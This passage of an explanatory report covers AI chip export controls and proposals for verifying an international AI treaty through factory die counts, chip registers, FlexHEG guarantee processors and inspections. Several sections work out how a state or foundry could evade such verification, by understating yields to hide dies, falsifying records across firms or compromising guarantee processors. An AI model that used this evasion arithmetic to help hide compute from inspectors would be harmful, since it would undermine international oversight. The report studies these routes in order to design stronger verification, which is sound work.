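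Tracking was not the main reason Chinese customers left, so Congress would probably win few of them back by dropping the Chip Security Act. The export bans and Beijing's preference for Huawei would remain. The bill could still do some harm by giving Beijing an easy argument to use with buyers in other countries.

### Few Chinese chips abroad

Announcements of Chinese AI chip exports have been easier to find than deliveries. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei. Earlier that month, BIS had warned companies that using certain Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could break US export rules because the chips had probably been designed or made in violation of those rules. Foreign buyers of Huawei's chips therefore take a legal risk that they would not take with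 Nvidia's.

Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei supplied limited volumes of AI chips to other countries where demand was particularly strong. He did not name the countries or customers, or give quantities. He also said that Huawei had no plans for a full international expansion because it could not satisfy demand even in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* concludes that the next generation of chips will be available only in China, which goes further than Xu's statement.

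Chinese cloud companies could also take the chips abroad themselves and rent them out. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence of any Chinese-owned and Chinese-operated data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

Beijing could still choose to supply an important foreign customer. But to match the 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States authorised for G42, counting each as a B300, Huawei would have to supply about 236,000 Ascend 950s, or 16 per cent of its estimated output for 2026. That would be a large share to send to one customer while Chinese companies are short of chips. Supplying 2,000 chips to a bank or a ministry would be much easier.

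Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to meet 39 per cent of China's demand in 2026 and more than all of it in 2028, which would leave chips to export. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Both forecasts can be right, because Bernstein compares supply with Chinese demand and Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's worldwide production. Huawei might then have some chips to export, but far too few to replace Nvidia outside China.

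### The satellite precedent

Opponents of the chip bills often cite what happened to American satellite makers. Reports in 1998 that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets led Congress to put commercial communications satellites under ITAR, the rules for weapons exports. These rules also covered American parts inside foreign satellites, so foreign manufacturers developed "ITAR-free" satellites, which they sold as containing no American parts. Tiahrt, who voted to put satellites under ITAR, now considers that a mistake. He writes that the Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the restrictions were harming American industry and national security, and that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform them.

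American manufacturers lost market share. Industry estimates commonly put their share of the world market above 60 per cent in the late 1990s and between about 30 and 50 per cent a decade later. The range is wide because some estimates are based on satellites ordered and others on revenue or exports. Only a few dozen large commercial orders were placed in a typical year, so a few contracts could also change the percentages considerably.

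Other factors besides ITAR may have reduced the American share of the satellite market. Demand fell sharply after 1999, when the satellite-phone company Iridium went bankrupt and investors lost interest in similar projects. European governments had supported their own manufacturers for decades, and mergers made those companies stronger competitors just as orders became scarce. Some American share would probably have gone to Europe anyway. But companies would hardly have advertised satellites as ITAR-free if customers had not cared, so the United States must have lost some sales because of the rules, though the market-share figures don't measure how many.

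The satellite precedent is strongest as a warning that Chinese companies could market AI chips as free of American tracking, just as European companies marketed satellites as free of American parts. It also supports Tiahrt's point that rules written into law are slow to correct, although the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce waive the location requirements in some circumstances.

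The comparison is weaker on supply. European companies could already build complete satellites in 1998 and mainly had to replace American components. Outside China, leading-edge chip fabrication still depends on American tools, which bring the chips under the foreign direct product rule. A European designer that wanted to sell an "American-free" AI chip could have it made only in China, where SMIC and Huawei are themselves short of capacity. Even satellites were hard to build without American parts. Thales Alenia Space, the main seller of ITAR-free satellites, gave up the product line in 2013 after it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some of the components.

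The burden on buyers also differs. ITAR made satellite customers wait for licences and put technical discussions under US control, while a delay-based location check requires little more than a software update. If Commerce required only that check, fewer buyers would have reason to leave US suppliers than in the satellite case. Licence requirements for whole countries, such as those BIS imposed on Malaysia and four others in November 2026, are much closer to what satellite buyers faced.

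### How much leverage remains

Chinese companies still lose a great deal without Nvidia. Smugglers ask about $1 million for a server with B300 chips and can't meet demand, according to 莊's article. Eight B300s would cost about $320,000 at the price Epoch AI gives. Even allowing for the rest of the machine, buyers are paying a large premium for hardware without Nvidia's support. A company willing to pay that much would presumably accept a cheap location check in return for legal supplies, if Beijing let it.

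Home production is nevertheless reducing the damage a cutoff can do. In the earlier formula, with σ = 3 and ς = 1.5, losing all foreign supply multiplies a buyer's costs by 25 if it gets a fifth of its inputs at home. The factor drops to 6.6 if the home share is 39 per cent, Bernstein's figure for 2026, and to 2.8 if it is 60 per cent. Bernstein's figure only roughly approximates a share of spending, and the formula understates how much a cutoff would raise costs now because Huawei is short of capacity.

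The United States therefore has more to offer Chinese companies than Huawei's growing sales suggest. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 880,000 chips for China. If all had been H200s, they would have equalled Huawei's estimated output for the year. But Washington can trade that supply for inspections only if it is willing to sell and Beijing is willing to let companies buy. Neither condition held in December 2026, when Congress was preparing to ban sales of the better chips and Chinese regulators were steering companies towards Huawei.

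American leverage is stronger over buyers in the rest of the world. A cloud company in Jakarta that wants 20,000 AI chips can't get them from Huawei, and the main alternatives to Nvidia are other American designers, whose exports would be subject to the same law, so it would probably accept location checks. A company that needs only a few hundred chips has more choice, especially if Beijing wants to win over its government. If Bernstein is right about a Chinese surplus in 2028, these smaller buyers will probably be the first able to refuse American conditions.

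## 2023 to 2026: using chip factories to verify an international agreement

The United States attaches conditions to chips mainly to keep computing power away from China. Since 2023 researchers have suggested also using control of chip manufacturing to check that the United States, China and other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, and few factories can make them. Inspectors could count the chips at those factories, register each one and follow it to a data centre that its owner has declared. No government has agreed to such a system.

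### From the factory to a declared data centre

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest versions. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and international officials would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would take five years to reach the banned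 level.

Under the draft, inspectors would also monitor the factories that make processors and memory, and the companies that test, package and assemble them. Production would stop wherever inspectors could not monitor it.

Other proposals focus on registration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and logging each transfer until the chip is destroyed. Members of the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would promise not to use their chips for excessively risky training, and non-members would face restrictions on buying them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that factories report volumes, specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare these reports with production logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases. *Nuclear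 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) would register chipmaking machines as well as chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

BIS already receives quarterly reports from foundries, but only on certain chips made for certain designers. A treaty register would have to cover every AI chip, including those SMIC makes for Huawei, and Chinese officials would need to check the American entries. Ansari considers a register feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

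### Counting the dies on a thousand wafers

Inspectors cannot follow a chip that the factory never declared, so the register depends on the first count. The number of dies of area A that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is roughly

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where the subtraction allows for incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and the H100's 814 square millimetres, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. A thousand wafers therefore hold about 63,000 candidate dies before defects.

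If the foundry declares that 60 per cent of the dies work when 62 per cent do, it reports 37,800 good dies but has 39,060. The 1,260 hidden dies are enough to make more H100s than BIS lets a foreign data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence. At the speed assumed above, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. With the same understatement, a factory processing 20,000 wafers a month could hide 25,200 dies a month.

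An error of that size could be accidental, because yields change as engineers adjust a process. The yield also depends partly on how many defects a company decides to accept in a product. Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its processing blocks switched off, so a die with a few defects can still pass, and a die that fails as an H100 might work in a weaker product. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the declared yield with records from several companies.

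| Record | Who holds it | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started and finished | Foundry | Undeclared wafers |
| Test results and scrapped dies | Foundry or testing company | Good dies declared defective |
| Dies received and chips finished | Packager | Dies that disappeared between companies |
| HBM deliveries | Memory maker | Undeclared finished chips |
| Serial numbers | Packager, server maker and data centre | Chips that never reached their declared site |

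Scrapped dies could be the most useful evidence. In this example, the foundry has declared 25,200 dies defective, but 5 per cent of them work. If the foundry had to keep its rejects, inspectors who tested 59 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one working die. If someone had already removed the working dies, the scrap would be 1,260 dies short. Getting the same number of working dies by hiding whole wafers would take about 32 wafers, more than fit in one of the 25-wafer boxes that factories use to move them.

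Counting memory stacks would provide a separate check. An H100 has five working HBM stacks, so 1,260 undeclared chips would need 6,300 stacks, or 3.3 per cent more than the declared chips use. A packager could claim to have ruined that many stacks during assembly, so inspectors would need to see the failed packages too. The check would also miss a chip designed for other memory, as Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably is.

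These comparisons work best when the companies are under different governments. To falsify the records for an Nvidia chip consistently, someone might need help from a Taiwanese foundry and a South Korean memory maker. For an Ascend chip with Chinese memory, the designer, foundry and memory maker are all in China, and the Chinese government could order all three to provide matching false records.

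### Six layers of verification

Even a perfect count would not show how owners used the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into four questions: whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether known data centres did any other large-scale work, and whether there are hidden data centres. Factory accounting helps answer only the last question. Inspectors would check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

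A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever question was easiest to evade. Precise meters in every declared data centre would achieve little if the state could easily build a secret one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each meant to answer all four questions independently:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
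- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with repeating parts of the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. They would also make the technical methods harder to defeat. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Falsifying yields might take fewer people, although someone would still have to collect the hidden dies and have them packaged.

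Baker and colleagues expect that states can get around the technical methods until research improves them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists location verification and tamper-resistant hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

### A chip that both sides can trust

For export enforcement, only the American government has to trust the result. Nvidia designs the chip and controls its keys, and BIS can refuse further sales if a delay-based check fails, whatever the buyer thinks of the method. Under an international agreement, Chinese officials would also have to trust data from a California-designed chip in a Texas data centre, and American officials would have to trust data from a Huawei chip in Guizhou. Either government could have ordered its own designer to make the chip send false data.

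Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a device that could help verify an international agreement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record how much computation the chip does and which data it uses. The processor signs a statement about the work, so an inspector can check a claim without seeing the model itself. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets. Governments could use the device only to report on the work, or also to block work that breaks agreed rules.

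Both sides would first have to trust the guarantee processor. Adapting a commercial security chip would be quickest, but companies usually design those to stop ordinary criminals, not governments. A state might also suspect a hidden weakness, just as many people speculated that the National Security Agency had weakened two US encryption standards. The two sides could instead design a new processor together and justify every choice to each other.

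If the two sides could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. But either side could then shut down the other's computers by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so both would fear a kill switch, as Nvidia's customers do.

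The factories that made guarantee processors would also need inspectors. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing people from each bloc there, sending chips to randomly chosen testing centres and closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. This might deter a state that needed thousands of compromised devices to train a model, but it would do little against a thief, who might need only one to steal a finished model. The sample would also leave out any die that someone removed before the count, so inspectors would still need the wafer and scrap records.

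Access to the factories may be a bigger obstacle than the electronics. TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and Taiwan would have good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors. Taiwan might be more willing to accept an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, although Taiwan is not a member.

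### Will the technology arrive in time?

According to Ansari, nobody has yet manufactured a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attack. Ansari takes the earlier estimate that new on-chip features would need up to four years of development and another four of deployment, and combines it with a forecast of how long chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on those features. That period ends in about 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in the optimistic one. If companies started work in January 2027, chips with the features would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is too late in the pessimistic scenario but soon enough in the optimistic one.

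The forecast is the weaker half of the argument because its two dates are scenarios that Ansari did not calculate from factory plans. TSMC is still building most of its leading-edge capacity in Taiwan, and its leading-edge plants abroad are in the United States and Japan, which would probably join any agreement. Huawei's output is still a few per cent of Nvidia's. Under export controls, Chinese factories give buyers an alternative to American conditions, but if China joined an agreement, those factories would be more sites to inspect. The main danger would be a large producer outside the agreement.

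Better training methods could be a more urgent problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 1,260 hidden chips could do two years from now what takes 11,340 today, so inspectors would have to reduce their counting errors every year. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training. Governments might find that restriction harder to accept than a count of chips.

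The millions of chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Optimists argue that data centres replace their equipment quickly and that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues, and Epoch AI expects it to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 1 per cent of the chips shipped in 2023 went missing, nearly 40,000 would be unaccounted for.

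Chips can also remain usable after companies replace them. At the failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, about 98 per cent would still work after five years. Companies retire them because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, but a government with a secret data centre might accept the higher bill. An agreement would therefore need inspectors to watch the disposal of old chips as well as the production of new ones.

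Aarne and Petrie think that a census could find most existing chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own them. They concede it could not prove that no government had a secret data centre. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to count, since owners who declared them would be admitting to a crime, and an amnesty might be necessary.

Replacing 4 million chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching monitoring devices to existing machines instead, though the most thorough devices would require companies to redesign the networking hardware around the chips. Research funding has been scarce; Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024.

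A stronger reply is that production is hard to hide. A leading-edge factory needs a great deal of power, thousands of workers and machines from a few suppliers, and satellites can see one under construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes registering the production sites of key suppliers with a central verifier, which would make a secret factory even harder to equip. But this doesn't help much against false records at a known factory, because satellite images wouldn't show that it had made 2 per cent more good dies than it reported.

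### The nuclear comparison

Many of these proposals borrow from the IAEA, which compares countries' declarations of nuclear material with its own inspections. Ansari finds that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, require expensive plants to make, and come in quantities that officials can count. Baker (2023), quoted by Ansari, argues that with some preparation the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome.

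Each chip can carry its own number, which makes chips easier to account for than uranium powder. But smuggled chips are harder to detect, because they look like any other electronics, while nuclear material gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up. Counting chips also cannot stop anyone from copying an existing trained model, because the model is a file.

The IAEA's record is also a reason not to rely on accounting alone. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. It depends on member states' consent and refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Even if inspectors proved that either country had hidden chips, they might be unable to make that country give them up.

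### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China began a much more limited discussion in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange was due by November. As reported, neither announcement commits either country to register chips, open factories or admit inspectors.

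For now, any practical experience must come from American export controls. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that those controls could test methods that a later agreement might use. A trial could show how often a location check raises a false alarm or how many inspectors a data centre needs. But Chinese officials would learn little from it unless they could examine the equipment and results themselves.
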